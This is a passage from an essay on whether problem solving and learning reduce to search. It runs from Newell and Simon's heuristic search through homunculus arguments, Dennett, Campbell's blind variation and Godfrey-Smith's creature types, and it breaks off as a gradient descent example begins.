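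To model the graph, Newell and Simon wrote condition-action rules, such as "if a letter in this column has just received a value, work through the column". For the person they studied most closely on DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, a small set of rules reproduced most of the steps, though in some places no rule applied or the wrong one did. In the records, people went forward a little at a time, tested consequences and backed up. People also used different problem spaces, so no single program fit everybody.

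This is much better evidence than the Logic Theorist's 38 proofs, because it covers the order of steps and the mistakes along the way. But Newell and Simon wrote the rules after reading the transcript that the rules had to match, so they were partly fitting a model to known data. Thinking aloud also misses whatever a person can't put into words. People can even learn to solve a puzzle without being able to describe what they have learned, and a transcript would then leave out much of the explanation. Newell, Shaw and Simon had already cautioned in 1958 that talking aloud is behaviour, and that what it reveals about inner processes is a separate question.

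### Simon's safe

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) uses an imaginary safe to show how a search can become so much shorter. The lock has ten dials, each with 100 settings, so there are 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ combinations. A burglar who tries them blindly will need, on average, about half that many trials, or 5 × 10¹⁹. But if the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at the correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, with about 50 trials for each, and open the safe after about 500.

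The burglar who hears the clicks can open the faulty safe faster without being cleverer, because he can tell when part of the combination is right before he has found the rest. If only five dials clicked, he would set those in about 250 trials and then need an average of five billion for the other five. Column arithmetic helps the puzzle solver in the same way, since she can establish that T = 0 before she knows anything about the other letters.

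Simon concluded that selectivity in choosing which paths to try always comes from some feedback of information from the environment. People can get this feedback by trying a path and seeing whether it brings the solution closer, or from earlier experience, by starting with what worked on a similar problem. Simon compared problem solving to evolution, in which stable forms serve as building blocks for more complex ones. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later used Simon's account of problem solving in an argument about learning in general.

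In their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon set three conditions for intelligent search. The solutions must not be randomly distributed among the candidates, the solver must be able to detect the pattern, and she must be able to change what she tries next in response. If the solutions were randomly distributed, no solver could do better than another except by luck. A burglar who can't hear the faulty safe's clicks fails the second condition, and one who hears them but keeps turning the dials in a fixed order fails the third.

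### A finding or a definition?

Simon claimed that all human problem solving, including the most insightful, involves nothing more than "varying mixtures of trial and error and selectivity". In their lecture, published in 1976, Newell and Simon generalized this into the heuristic search hypothesis, which holds that a physical symbol system solves problems by generating symbol structures and modifying them step by step until it produces a solution. By a physical symbol system they meant a machine that can hold, create, change and copy patterns that can stand for things. They thought that people and suitably programmed computers were both such systems.

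They presented the hypothesis as a generalization from evidence, but two features of their terms make it hard to see what could count against it. The first is that a "varying mixture" may contain almost none of one ingredient. Simon allowed that past experience can remove trial and error altogether, as when somebody repeats a solution she remembers. If that still counts as a mixture, the claim covers blind guessing, perfect knowledge, and everything in between.

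The other is their definition of a problem. Newell and Simon wrote that we have a problem if we know what we want but don't immediately know how to get it, so that the process that generates our candidate solutions doesn't produce a solution at once. Anyone who solves a problem must therefore produce something else first. Since they counted even a sequence of steps with no errors as search, it follows almost by definition that people solve problems by search. Newell and Simon noticed this connection themselves. They wrote that early work on problem solving had been nearly synonymous with the study of search, and that one might ask whether it could have been otherwise.

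Suppose instead that a search must include at least one candidate that the solver evaluates and rejects. The claim that people solve problems by search can then be false, and it is false in some cases. Somebody who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 rejects nothing when she answers, and a practised pupil may solve a linear equation without considering a wrong step. People working on DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT for the first time clearly do search in this sense. The evidence from puzzles therefore supports the claim for unfamiliar problems with clear rules, but much less for routine inferences, such as inferring from rain that the streets are wet.

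The theory also contains claims that observation could have refuted under any definition. Simon and Newell held that people search one step at a time, that each elementary process takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds, that short-term memory holds only about seven symbols, and that storing a new symbol in long-term memory takes five or ten seconds. A person with these limits can't examine thousands of digit assignments in a few minutes. If laboratory subjects had solved such puzzles by searching several regions at once, that would have been evidence against the theory, but Simon and Newell reported no behaviour that called for this explanation.

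Much of this evidence is weaker support for the same-kind claim than it seems. Simon and Newell pointed out that an adaptive system's behaviour depends mainly on the task, and reveals the system's own make-up only where the task pushes the system to its limits. A person or program that solves the puzzle by columns will probably find T early, because the puzzle makes T easy to find. Newell, Shaw and Simon claimed only that one program could describe both people and machines at the level of information processes, and said that this implied no likeness between neurons and circuits.

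### Insight and the mutilated chessboard

Newell, Shaw and Simon argued that their theory could account for insight, in which the solver seems to grasp the answer all at once. They said an observer may see no trial and error because it happens out of sight. With the Logic Theorist, the amount an observer saw depended on how much of the program's record the computer printed. They also argued that understanding a problem's structure can consist in having a better way to generate candidates. Suppose the program must obtain "r implies (r or r)" by substitution in "p implies (q or p)". Comparing the first letters shows that r must replace p, so the program never tries anything else for p.

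The mutilated chessboard is a harder case. An ordinary board has 64 squares, and 32 dominoes can cover it if each covers two neighbouring squares. The problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares that remain when two diagonally opposite corner squares are cut off.

Most people start by placing dominoes, in their heads or on paper. Each attempt fails, but there are too many arrangements for a few failures to show that a covering is impossible. A short proof uses the colours and doesn't require trying any arrangements. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. A domino always covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each and can't cover this board.

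Newell and Simon suggested in their lecture that solving this problem may still involve search. The solver may have moved from searching among arrangements of dominoes to searching among ways of representing the board. They admitted that this second kind of search was largely unexplored.

Craig Kaplan and Simon explored it in *In Search of Insight* (1990). They gave people different versions of the board, including one with blank squares, one with coloured squares and one with the words "bread" and "butter" on alternate squares. People had the most trouble with the blank board and did best with "bread" and "butter", which draw attention to how neighbouring squares form pairs. Kaplan and Simon proposed that people first search among coverings, and look for another representation when they keep failing. A useful heuristic at that point is to notice what stays the same across failures, such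 as that the two squares left uncovered always have the same colour.

Their account makes insight less mysterious, and the effect of the labels shows that cues in the problem guide people to the solution. But a critic can object that it stretches the word "search". When we search for a way of placing the dominoes, we can say what the candidates are, how to produce the next one and when to reject it. Nobody has a list of all possible ways to represent a chessboard, or a general procedure for producing the next. Somebody who thinks about edges, then symmetry, then colour, and drops the first two, has searched among representations in the ordinary sense. But somebody who immediately notices the colours and sees the proof has not dropped any representation, and saying that she searched adds nothing to saying that she noticed them.

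If every representation had to come from a search, a regress would also follow. A search among representations needs a way of describing them, and finding that description would take another search, and so on. Kaplan and Simon's solver avoids this because her search starts with an ability to notice colour, which she did not have to search for. The General Problem Solver avoids it because its search starts with differences and actions that a programmer supplied. Hubert Dreyfus attacked the theory on this last point.

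## Explaining intelligence by parts that have none

A theory of vision might propose that the eyes send an image to the brain, where something looks at it. The theory then has to explain how that something sees. If it sees by looking at another image, the explanation never ends. Critics have raised this homunculus ("little man") objection against many theories of the mind. Nizami (2017), in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, notes that Descartes already warned against imagining a viewer inside the brain, and quotes Allen Newell's 1980 remark that many psychological models keep the little man and rename him "the executive".

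In a play by Molière, a would-be doctor explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a power to make people sleep. Saying that people plan well because they have an inner executive who plans well is the same kind of explanation. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner complained that inner mental causes were too easy to invent, and wanted psychology to do without them. Others thought a theory could include inner agents temporarily, as long as it replaced them later.

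### Attneave's and Fodor's little men

The American psychologist Fred Attneave replied to the objection in 1961. In the passages that Nizami quotes, he says that a regress arises only if theorists make the homunculus do everything. A homunculus could contain a smaller one, which could contain another, if each had an outer layer of functions that the next one lacked. If a person does ten jobs and each layer takes over one of them, no jobs remain after ten layers and the series ends.

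Nizami argues that Attneave's proposal can't work because nested controllers must all have the same responsibilities. They would if each layer passed on its whole job, but Attneave supposed that each layer keeps part of it. A different weakness of the proposal is that a homunculus with fewer jobs doesn't necessarily have easier ones. The innermost homunculus might only have to recognize good chess moves, but that ability would still need explaining.

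Fodor's *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (1968) gave a deliberately silly account of how people tie their shoes. A little man in the head keeps a library. When somebody wants to tie her shoes, the little man takes down the volume *Tying One's Shoes* and reads the instruction to take the left free end of the lace in the left hand. He presses a button labelled with that instruction, and cogs and levers move the person's hand. He continues until he reads the word "end", then returns the book to its shelf.

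In Fodor's expanded version, the little man telephones a foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces instead of pressing a button. One of the foreman's workers looks for traces of shoelace in what the senses report, and another bends and straightens the fingers of the left hand. Fodor used the little man as a temporary stand-in for abilities that psychologists could not yet explain, to make the gap in the theory obvious. The finished theory would consist of instructions that mention no unexplained mental process.

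### Dennett's committee

Dennett (1975), in *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*, turned this idea into a general procedure. In an earlier book he had scorned theories that replaced the little man with a committee, and he now called his scorn a big mistake. He began with the division of labour among the sciences. Economists can assume that people know what they want and reason about how to get it, and explain prices on that basis. Psychologists have to explain how there can be such people, so they can't assume intelligence from the start.

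Dennett took his procedure from programmers. A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English divides the problem into smaller ones, such as recognizing that a sentence is a question and telling its subject from its predicate. At first, each part of the design is a homunculus with a purpose, information and a strategy. The programmer replaces each homunculus with several less clever ones, and continues until the simplest only have to pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do. Dennett compared the intelligence assumed along the way to a loan. Once the program runs, the programmer has repaid the loan, and the theory has "discharged" its homunculi. He claimed only that a running program proves that some ability is mechanically possible, not that people do the task in the same way.

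### Sorting five cards

Suppose somebody picks up the cards 9, 4, 10, 2 and 7 and puts them in rising order. An office of clerks could divide this task as follows:

1. The manager orders one pass along the hand after another, and stops when a pass ends without any exchange of cards.
2. On each pass, her assistant moves from left to right and points to each pair of neighbouring cards in turn.
3. A third clerk exchanges the two cards if the left one is higher, and otherwise leaves them alone.
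4. This clerk has two helpers. One reports which of two numbers is larger, and the other swaps the cards in two places.

| Pass | Hand before | Exchanges | Hand after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 4, 10, 2, 7 | 3 | 4, 9, 2, 7, 10 |
| 2 | 4, 9, 2, 7, 10 | 2 | 4, 2, 7, 9, 10 |
| 3 | 4, 2, 7, 9, 10 | 1 | 2, 4, 7, 9, 10 |
| 4 | 2, 4, 7, 9, 10 | 0 | 2, 4, 7, 9, 10 |

The office makes 16 comparisons and 6 exchanges. Nobody in it has to look at the whole hand or know what sorting is. The manager only needs a counter that she sets to zero before each pass and reads afterwards. A circuit can replace the helper who compares numbers. In binary, 9 is 1001 and 4 is 0100. The circuit compares digits from left to right until two differ, and the number with the 1 there is larger. A few switches are enough to compare two digits.

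The method always works, and none of the clerks has to understand why. Each exchange puts one pair of cards in the right order without changing the order of any other pair. Five cards form only ten pairs, so the exchanges must end, and a hand with no neighbours out of order is sorted. The person who designed the office did understand this. Discharging the clerks therefore explains how the office sorts, but not how anybody invented the method. Dennett thought such invention must involve trial and selection.

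The office, like the pocket calculator, never tries an answer and rejects it. A theory can therefore replace all its homunculi with parts that have no intelligence without supporting the claim that reasoning is search.

### From unintelligent parts to machines

Dennett wanted to show that any adequate psychology, not just one already written as a program, would end in steps a machine can do. He relied on Church's thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing reached independently in 1936. According to the thesis, a Turing machine can do any calculation that a clerk could do with pencil and paper by following a finite list of exact instructions, without using ingenuity.

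A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares and a head that reads one square at a time. For each internal state and each symbol, a finite table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. A very short table is enough to add one to a binary number. Starting from the right-hand end, the machine changes each 1 to 0 and moves left until it reaches a 0 or a blank, which it changes to 1 before stopping. For example, it turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve).

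Nobody can prove Church's thesis, because "with no ingenuity" is not a mathematical term. But several very different definitions of what a clerk can calculate turned out to cover exactly the same functions, and nobody has found a counterexample. Dennett used the thesis in an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. A psychology that explains intelligence can't rely, in the end, on intelligence that it leaves unexplained.
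2. So its smallest parts must do only tasks that require no intelligence.
3. Any fool could do such tasks by following exact instructions.
4. By Church's thesis, a Turing machine can do whatever a fool can do in that way.
5. So a machine can do all the basic tasks in any psychology that explains intelligence.

If this is right, dualists, who think the mind is not physical, can't escape mechanism by hoping for another explanation of intelligence, unless Church's thesis is false. Dennett started from the rule against assuming what one has to explain, not from the belief that everything is physical, and argued that this rule gives people a reason to become materialists. Darwin had given a materialistic explanation of design in nature that did not assume a purpose behind it, and nobody had found another explanation that avoided that assumption.

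Dennett admitted making two assumptions that nobody could prove, namely that Church's thesis is true and that a complete psychology is possible in principle. Without the second assumption, someone could accept all five steps and still hold that intelligence has no explanation.

### Mathematical insight

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine can equal a human mathematician, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books of 1989 and 1994. Both relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any formal system *F* that includes basic arithmetic and whose rules a machine could apply, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence *G* that is true if and only if *F* can't prove it. If *F* is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, *F* can't prove *G*, so *G* is true. Lucas concluded that, for any consistent machine,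 a person can see that *G* is true although the machine can't prove it.

Critics reply that the person has established only that *G* is true if *F* is consistent, and *F* can prove this conditional as well. To assert *G* by itself, she must know that *F* is consistent. If *F* is complicated enough to match all of her mathematical reasoning, she may have no way of knowing this. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, built a system for arithmetic and trusted it until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902.

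In a footnote to his paper, Dennett gives another reply, pointing out that programs often use heuristics because no known procedure is guaranteed to find the solution. A computer that carries out exact orders can therefore still make guesses about mathematics, many of them good and some wrong. Gödel's theorem doesn't limit how well a fallible machine can guess, because it applies to what a consistent system can prove.

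Suppose brains do use some physical process that no computer could imitate, as Penrose suggested. The explanation could still stop at parts with no intelligence, because the process would not understand any mathematics. But step 3 of Dennett's argument would fail, since a task that requires no intelligence need not be one that a fool could do from instructions. An atom needs no intelligence to decay, but no list of instructions determines when it will. Church's thesis is only about what clerks can calculate. Dennett's conclusion needs something closer to the physical Church–Turing thesis, the stronger claim that a Turing machine could simulate every physical process.

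### Computation and its observer

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) traces the view that thinking is computation back to the Church–Turing thesis and Turing's 1950 paper. He objects that a physical system is a computer only if an observer treats its physical states as symbols. Searle suggests that by a loose enough standard, the wall behind him is running a word processor, because some pattern of movement among its molecules matches the structure of the program.

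A single gate from the card-sorting circuit illustrates Searle's point. Suppose its output voltage is high when both input voltages are high and low otherwise. If a high voltage stands for 1 and a low one for 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes "and". If a high voltage stands for 0 and a low one for 1, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the same gate computes "or". The gate's physical properties don't determine which reading is correct. He concludes that discharging the homunculi inside the machine leaves one outside it, the person who reads the voltages as numbers.

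Defenders of computational psychology answer that the voltages depend on one another in the same way whatever anyone calls them. A machine with suitable gates and a mechanical arm would sort real cards even with nobody watching. With a different hand, it would make different exchanges, whereas the wall wouldn't change correspondingly. Dennett had already suggested in 1975 that a physical state has a meaning because of the role it normally plays in a well-designed organization. Searle rejects this because he thinks roles and functions are also relative to an observer.

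Searle's objection does not challenge the stopping claim, since he believes that nerve cells produce thought without attributing understanding to any single cell. But if his objection is right, finding that a brain and a machine carry out the same computation would not show that they do the same kind of thing, because what each computes would depend partly on how an observer interprets it.

### Parts and persons

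In 1971, Anthony Kenny gave the name "homunculus fallacy" to describing parts of a person in words that apply only to whole persons. He was following Wittgenstein, who wrote that only living human beings, and things that behave like them, can be said to see or to be conscious. Kenny thought such descriptions hide how much remains to be explained. For example, a theorist who writes that the brain reads a map may forget that reading still has to be explained.

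In 2003 the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker went further, arguing that it makes no sense to say that a brain decides or believes something, so no experiment could show that it does. They called talking this way the mereological fallacy, from the Greek word for "part". According to Figdor's *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, Dennett replied that the parts have these abilities only in a diluted form, which he called "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo". The card-sorting office suggests a simpler reply, that an explanation needs words like "decides" only until it is finished. Once a circuit has replaced the helper who "reports which number is larger", the theorist can describe the circuit's voltages and drop the word "reports".

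Figdor rejects both sides of this exchange. She thinks parts can literally have the abilities of the whole. As she describes it, Dennett's approach sets three conditions. The parts' abilities must differ from the ability being explained, those abilities must be simpler, and the division must continue until no mental ability is left. But explanations elsewhere in science often violate the first two conditions without harm. The molecules of a vibrating piano string also vibrate, and atomic nuclei rotate as planets do. These repetitions don't bother anybody, because people are familiar with rotation and have equations for identifying it in things of any size.

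Figdor believes that psychologists are now acquiring such equations. Her main example is the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978 for choices between two options. Suppose a person has to tell whether a blurred picture shows a house or a face. In the model, she gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, and then answers. Say each glimpse counts +1 for "house" or −1 for "face", and is correct 70% of the time. With a threshold of 2 in either direction, she needs 3.4 glimpses on average and is right 84% of the time. Raising the threshold to 3 makes her slower but more accurate, so that she needs 6.4 glimpses on average and is right 93% of the time. Researchers have also applied the model to decisions by fruit flies. If the behaviour of a group of neurons fitted it, Figdor would see no reason to deny that the neurons decide in the same sense as the person does.

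Figdor's argument counts against the requirement that intelligence fade out gradually, but not against the stopping claim. She accepts that scientists would still have to explain how things at each level where an ability occurs come to have it. A body has a limited number of levels, so if groups of neurons decide and single molecules don't, at some level things that decide must be made of parts that don't. Her example even supports Dennett, because the model describes deciding as adding up scores and comparing the total with a threshold, and a simple circuit can do both.

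### Cells as agents

Levin and Dennett (2020), in *Cognition all the way down*, seem to oppose this approach. Michael Levin is a biologist who studies how cells build and repair bodies. He and Dennett complain that biologists have been too cautious about describing cells and tissues in terms of goals and information, and compare this caution to the behaviourists' refusal to mention beliefs. *Time to treat cells as agents with agendas* (2020), a short summary of their essay, gives one of their practical reasons: engineers who try to control every detail of what cells do will fail to make working organs.

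Levin and Dennett describe cells as agents, "even if unthinking ones". They don't use "all the way down" to mean that every part has a mind because its own parts have minds, which would bring back the regress. They point out that engineers have had a science of mechanisms that pursue goals since the 1940s. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20 degrees using a metal strip that has no goal but bends as it warms and breaks a circuit. Levin and Watson (2025), in *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down*, likewise accept that biochemical, physical and electrical events carry out everything that cells do.

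*Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) suggests that cognition may begin even below the cell, in networks of molecules or in some materials. It cites simulated gene networks that can be conditioned like Pavlov's dogs. Activating one gene has no effect on a particular output at first, but it does after the gene has been repeatedly activated together with another. Researchers simulate these networks with logical rules or equations, so even if this counts as learning, it can be explained in steps that need no intelligence, and the regress still stops, at genes rather than neurons.

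Chis-Ciure and Levin treat intelligence as a matter of degree. They adapt Newell and Simon's problem spaces to cells and define search efficiency as

*K* = log₁₀ (average cost of a random walk to the goal ÷ average cost for the system).

A system with *K* = 0 does no better than chance, and each further unit means that it reaches the goal with a tenth of the effort. In Simon's example of the safe, hearing the dials click cuts the average number of trials from 5 × 10¹⁹ to 500 (*K* = 17). Under Chis-Ciure and Levin's assumptions, an amoeba following a chemical signal is about 200 times as efficient as a random walk (*K* = 2.3), and flatworms regrowing their heads in the presence of barium, which is toxic to them, are about 10²¹ times as efficient (*K* = 21). Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that such figures are only as good as the random walk chosen for comparison.

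A high *K* doesn't require a mind. Suppose a bead slides down a groove in ten steps. A bead that moved up or down at random, and couldn't leave the groove at the top, would take 100 steps on average, so the sliding bead has *K* = 1. Chis-Ciure and Levin could exclude it because their definition refers to goals that belong to the system itself, and a bead has none. But then *K* measures how efficiently a system pursues a goal without explaining how it came to have one.

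Some critics think the vocabulary goes beyond the evidence. Figdor, for example, thinks biologists have credited cells with mental functions too freely. Chis-Ciure and Levin discuss the philosopher Fred Adams, who holds that real cognition requires representations that can be false, and a 2021 review by Loy and colleagues, which found that experiments on learning in single-celled organisms have not always replicated. In reply to Adams, Chis-Ciure and Levin point to flatworms in which a stable electrical pattern determines how many heads will grow after an injury. The pattern can call for two heads while the worm still has one, so it represents something other than the worm's present body.

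Levin doesn't insist on a sharp line between literal and figurative uses of "cognition". When an interviewer asked him about this in the John Templeton Foundation's *Can Cells Think?*, he said that everything scientists do is in some sense a metaphor and that good metaphors lead to new experiments. Such a metaphor can be useful to biologists without answering the philosophical question of where intelligence begins.

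### Explaining intelligence and explaining it away

People often feel diminished by this kind of explanation. Dennett discusses the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who described in a 1908 lecture how he had lain awake after drinking black coffee while ideas collided in his mind until pairs locked together. Poincaré could think of only two explanations for his discoveries, and neither seemed to leave him any credit. Either an unconscious part of him had better judgement than he did, which he said he would hate to accept, or a blind automaton was trying out all the combinations.

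Dennett answered that Poincaré was confusing explaining with explaining away. If an explanation of intelligence succeeds, none of the most basic parts will be intelligent, so nobody should expect to find a creative self among them. That doesn't mean there was no intelligence to explain, since the genius was Poincaré himself and no part of him needed to be one.

Some explanations do give us reason to attribute less intelligence. In an essay on Skinner in *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett considers why people hand their wallets to armed robbers. The usual explanation is that they believe they may otherwise be shot. If psychologists discovered that people do this only after conditioning, and keep doing it even after the robber shows them that the gun is empty, we would learn that the victims were much less intelligent than they had seemed.

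The victims' failure to respond to the empty gun would show a lack of intelligence. The simplicity of their nerve cells would not, since a victim who keeps her wallet when she sees the empty gun has equally simple ones. Similarly, a chess program's instructions only add, compare and copy numbers, but this can't show that the program lacks intelligence, any more than the chemistry of Poincaré's neurons shows that he lacked it. Evidence against the program's intelligence would have to come from its play, for example if it kept defending against a threat that was no longer on the board.

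## Whether all learning rests on trial and selection

The clerks in the card-sorting office do not search for anything, but somebody had to invent their method. Dennett and the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that inventing and learning always depend, at some stage, on trying things and keeping what works. If they are right, even reasoning in which nobody can find a rejected candidate rests on search.

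### The law of effect

In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pulled a loop or pressed a lever. A cat would scratch, bite and squeeze at the bars until it happened to make the right movement. Over repeated trials it gradually dropped the useless movements and got out sooner. Thorndike (1911) generalized this in *Animal Intelligence* as the law of effect. An animal becomes more likely to repeat an act in the same situation if satisfaction closely follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. To keep the law from being empty, he described a satisfying state in terms of behavior, as one the animal does nothing to avoid and often tries to bring about.

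Suppose a cat is equally likely to scratch, bite, mew or pull the loop, so each act has one share in four. If every success gives pulling the loop one more share, its chance rises from 25% to 40% after one success and to 70% after six. The cat doesn't have to know how the loop works. Dennett's *Brainstorms* compares the law of effect with natural selection because neither theory has to assume any intelligence. Links between stimuli and responses form a varied population, and rewards make some of them more likely to recur while the others die out.

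The comparison is weaker on where the candidates come from. In 1948 B. F. Skinner reported that pigeons developed odd rituals when they received food at regular intervals, whatever they did. He thought the food had strengthened whatever movement it happened to follow. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated and extended his experiment and found a more orderly pattern, in which the birds did certain things just after food arrived and something else as the next delivery approached. They proposed one set of principles for how an animal comes to produce behaviour that suits a situation before any reward, and another for how reward eliminates some of that behaviour. On their account, the candidates aren't arbitrary, and a theory that describes only the effects of reward leaves out half of the explanation.

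### Campbell's blind variation

Campbell (1960), in *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes*, extended the idea from cats in boxes to all knowledge. He described a process with three parts. Something produces variations, something selects among them in a consistent way, and something preserves the ones selected. He made three claims about it:

- Every real increase in knowledge depends on blind variation and selective retention.
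- Many processes take a short cut, but they rely on knowledge about the world that came from earlier blind variation and selective retention.
- These short cuts also contain a blind variation of their own, which takes the place of physically trying things out.

Radar is one of Campbell's examples. A ship can find rocks by running into them, or it can use radar to send out pulses in every direction, including the many with no rocks, and the echoes show where not to steer. The pulses are blind trials that replace dangerous ones. He thought that eyesight is a similar substitute, and that natural selection produced eyes by a much slower process of trial.

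The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, quotes Campbell's explanations of "blind". The trials must be independent of the conditions in which they occur, and a correct trial must be no more likely at one point in the series than at another. Blind trials need not be random. A radar beam sweeps round in a regular order, and a locksmith who tries 0000, 0001, 0002 and so on is also proceeding blindly. Campbell excluded trials that use the direction of an earlier error to correct it. Where a process seems to work like that, he thought, a blind search must be going on at some other level.

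The argument for the theory is that someone who already knows which idea will work learns nothing by using it, and someone who doesn't know has to try. But people can also learn by observing. Someone who wants to know the colour of a door can look at it, without proposing green and then rejecting it. Campbell's third claim is supposed to cover such cases by finding blind variation within seeing itself. That is a claim about how eyes and brains work, so it needs evidence. Simonton, who has defended the theory for decades, acknowledges that Campbell mostly quoted philosophers who agreed with him and offered neither data nor a formal proof.

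### Dennett's information argument

Dennett tried to supply an argument that didn't depend on the details of eyes or brains. Dennett begins his 1975 paper with a remark by the poet Paul Valéry, that it takes two to invent anything, one who makes up combinations and another who chooses among them. He asks whether this is a generalization from experience or something that follows from the concept of invention. His argument treats learning as a change from an old design to a better one:

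1. Many new designs are possible, so something has to determine which one the learner ends up with. A new design therefore needs information.
2. This information comes from inside the learner, from outside, or from both.
3. If the old design already fixed the result, the learner has only carried out an existing plan and has learned nothing.
4. So if the learner did learn, something entered that the old design had not fixed.
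5. Nothing guaranteed in advance that this undesigned material would be useful.
6. So the improvement was either pure luck, or something selected what was useful from what was not.

A musical box that switches to its second tune at noon illustrates step 3. It behaves differently in the afternoon, but its maker had already determined how. If some feature of the box guaranteed that whatever came in would be useful, that feature would be part of the old design, and we would have to explain how the box had acquired it.

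Herbert Simon had allowed that problem solving can involve very little trial and error if the solver is selective enough. A grandmaster, for example, may think only of the right move and have nothing to reject. Dennett replies by asking how her generator, the part of a search that proposes candidates, became so selective. She may have tried weaker moves for years and lost. If a teacher told her which moves to consider, the same question applies to the teacher, and then to the players who discovered those moves. Dennett claims that tracing the source of selectivity always leads to an earlier process of generate-and-test.

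Unlike the regress of inner judges, this series leads back to cruder trials and eventually to mutations, which nobody designed. The argument is therefore one way to explain the intelligence in a good generator without presupposing intelligence.

The weak point is step 6. Suppose a colleague tells Alice that the code for the office door is 4071. Her old design did not determine that she would learn this, and she has improved, because she can now open the door. But she learned the code without trying and rejecting others. A footnote in *Brainstorms* acknowledges that a theory of learning has to account for cases where somebody tells us once what won't work and we remember it. One can say that Alice selects whom to believe, or that she selects this number from everything she hears that day. The rest of the dispute is mainly about whether that is selection in the same sense as a cat's dropping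 a useless movement.

### Darwinian, Skinnerian and Popperian creatures

Dennett also described a sequence of creatures in which the testing moves from the outside world into the head. *Brainstorms* has an early version, and he developed it in two books of the 1990s. Thin ice on a pond shows how the creatures differ:

- **Darwinian creatures** have behaviour that their genes fix. Some walk onto thin ice and others stay off it, and those that walk onto it drown and leave fewer descendants.
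- **Skinnerian creatures**, which he named after B. F. Skinner, can also learn by the law of effect. One of them steps onto the ice, gets cold and wet, and keeps off it afterwards.
- **Popperian creatures** try the step in their heads first. If the imagined result is bad, they stay on the bank. In the philosopher Karl Popper's phrase, this "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead".

Later Dennett added Gregorian creatures, which use tools that others have made, above all language. A Gregorian creature can read a sign that says the ice is thin.

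Each kind depends on earlier selection. The Skinnerian creature learns to avoid the ice only because it finds cold water unpleasant, and natural selection has eliminated lineages that found it pleasant. The Popperian creature needs what *Brainstorms* calls an inner environment, which is any region inside it that responds to possible behaviours and makes some of them more likely. This definition doesn't require understanding, so it doesn't bring back a homunculus. An inner environment is useful only if the behaviour it favours usually succeeds outside. Creatures whose inner environment favours walking on thin ice tend to drown, so natural selection can improve inner environments. Experience can change them too, so a creature may learn how to learn.

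The Popperian stage matters to the search claim because it is search in the ordinary sense, but it is not clear how many animals have reached it. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, objects that Dennett sometimes defined the stage too broadly, counting every animal that uses information to filter which new acts it tries. That would include fish. But a filter need not test anything, and Godfrey-Smith argues that generate-and-test takes place in the head only if something there assesses the consequences of each act.

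He thinks this may require causal reasoning. Suppose the wind shakes a branch and fruit falls. Many animals could learn to expect fruit when the wind blows, but fewer could work out that they might shake the branch themselves. Alex Taylor and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows and two-year-old children a puzzle box with the same structure. The children worked out the new action from what they had seen, but the crows, which could learn by reward, did not. People are clearly Popperian creatures, but Godfrey-Smith says it is not completely clear that any other animal is.

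### Learning by association

Godfrey-Smith also adds a kind of creature that Dennett left out. Humean creatures, named after David Hume, learn that one event predicts another. In classical conditioning, for example, Pavlov's dogs heard a bell before food arrived and came to salivate at the bell. The dogs didn't have to try anything, because they were tracking a correlation between two events that happened whatever they did.

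Three nerve cells can do this. Suppose cell A responds to food, cell B responds to the bell, and both connect to cell C, which triggers salivation when its input is at least 1. A's connection has strength 1 and B's only 0.2, so at first the bell alone does nothing. If B's connection gains 0.2 each time B and C are active together, it reaches 1 after four pairings of bell and food. The bell alone then makes C fire, although the cells never produced a candidate connection and discarded it.

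Learning by reward is more demanding, since the animal has to register what followed from its own act and let this affect what it does later. An animal that can only associate events might notice that food arrives whenever a lever goes down, and get ready to eat each time, but it would have no reason to press the lever. An animal that could not tell good results from bad could still learn which events go together. If natural selection had given it a useful response to food, it could learn to make that response earlier.

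The distribution of the two abilities among animals fits this difference. A 2013 review of learning in invertebrates, which Godfrey-Smith relies on, found reports of classical conditioning in almost every major group of animals with a left and a right side, including a worm with 302 nerve cells, and even in a sea anemone. Reports of learning by reward came from fewer groups, all of which could also learn by association. Godfrey-Smith infers that evolution probably produced association first, though he warns that some reports may be missing only because nobody ran the right experiment. Some specialists also doubt that experiments can separate the two kinds of learning cleanly. When a rat presses a lever and gets food, it may simply be associating the feeling of pressing with the food.

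Some learning by association looks more like testing. In an experiment that Godfrey-Smith describes, rats drank a sweet mixture of orange and lime. Some then drank unsweetened lime, while others drank sweetened lime. The rats that drank unsweetened lime later showed a stronger preference for orange, as if they had worked out that the sugar came with the orange. One could describe this as rejecting the hypothesis that lime was the source of the sugar, or as a change in the strength of a connection, and the rats' preferences don't show which description is right.

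If Godfrey-Smith is right about the simple cases, the law of effect doesn't cover all learning. He agrees with Dennett that selection comes first overall, since natural selection built the mechanism of association, but that mechanism does not itself work by selection.

### Gradient descent

Gradient descent, which engineers use to train most neural networks, is a clearer test because they can inspect every step. A neural network contains many adjustable numbers called weights, and training changes them to reduce the network's errors. Suppose a network has only one weight, *w*, and its error is (*w* − 3)². The error is smallest when *w* = 3, but training starts at *w* = 0.

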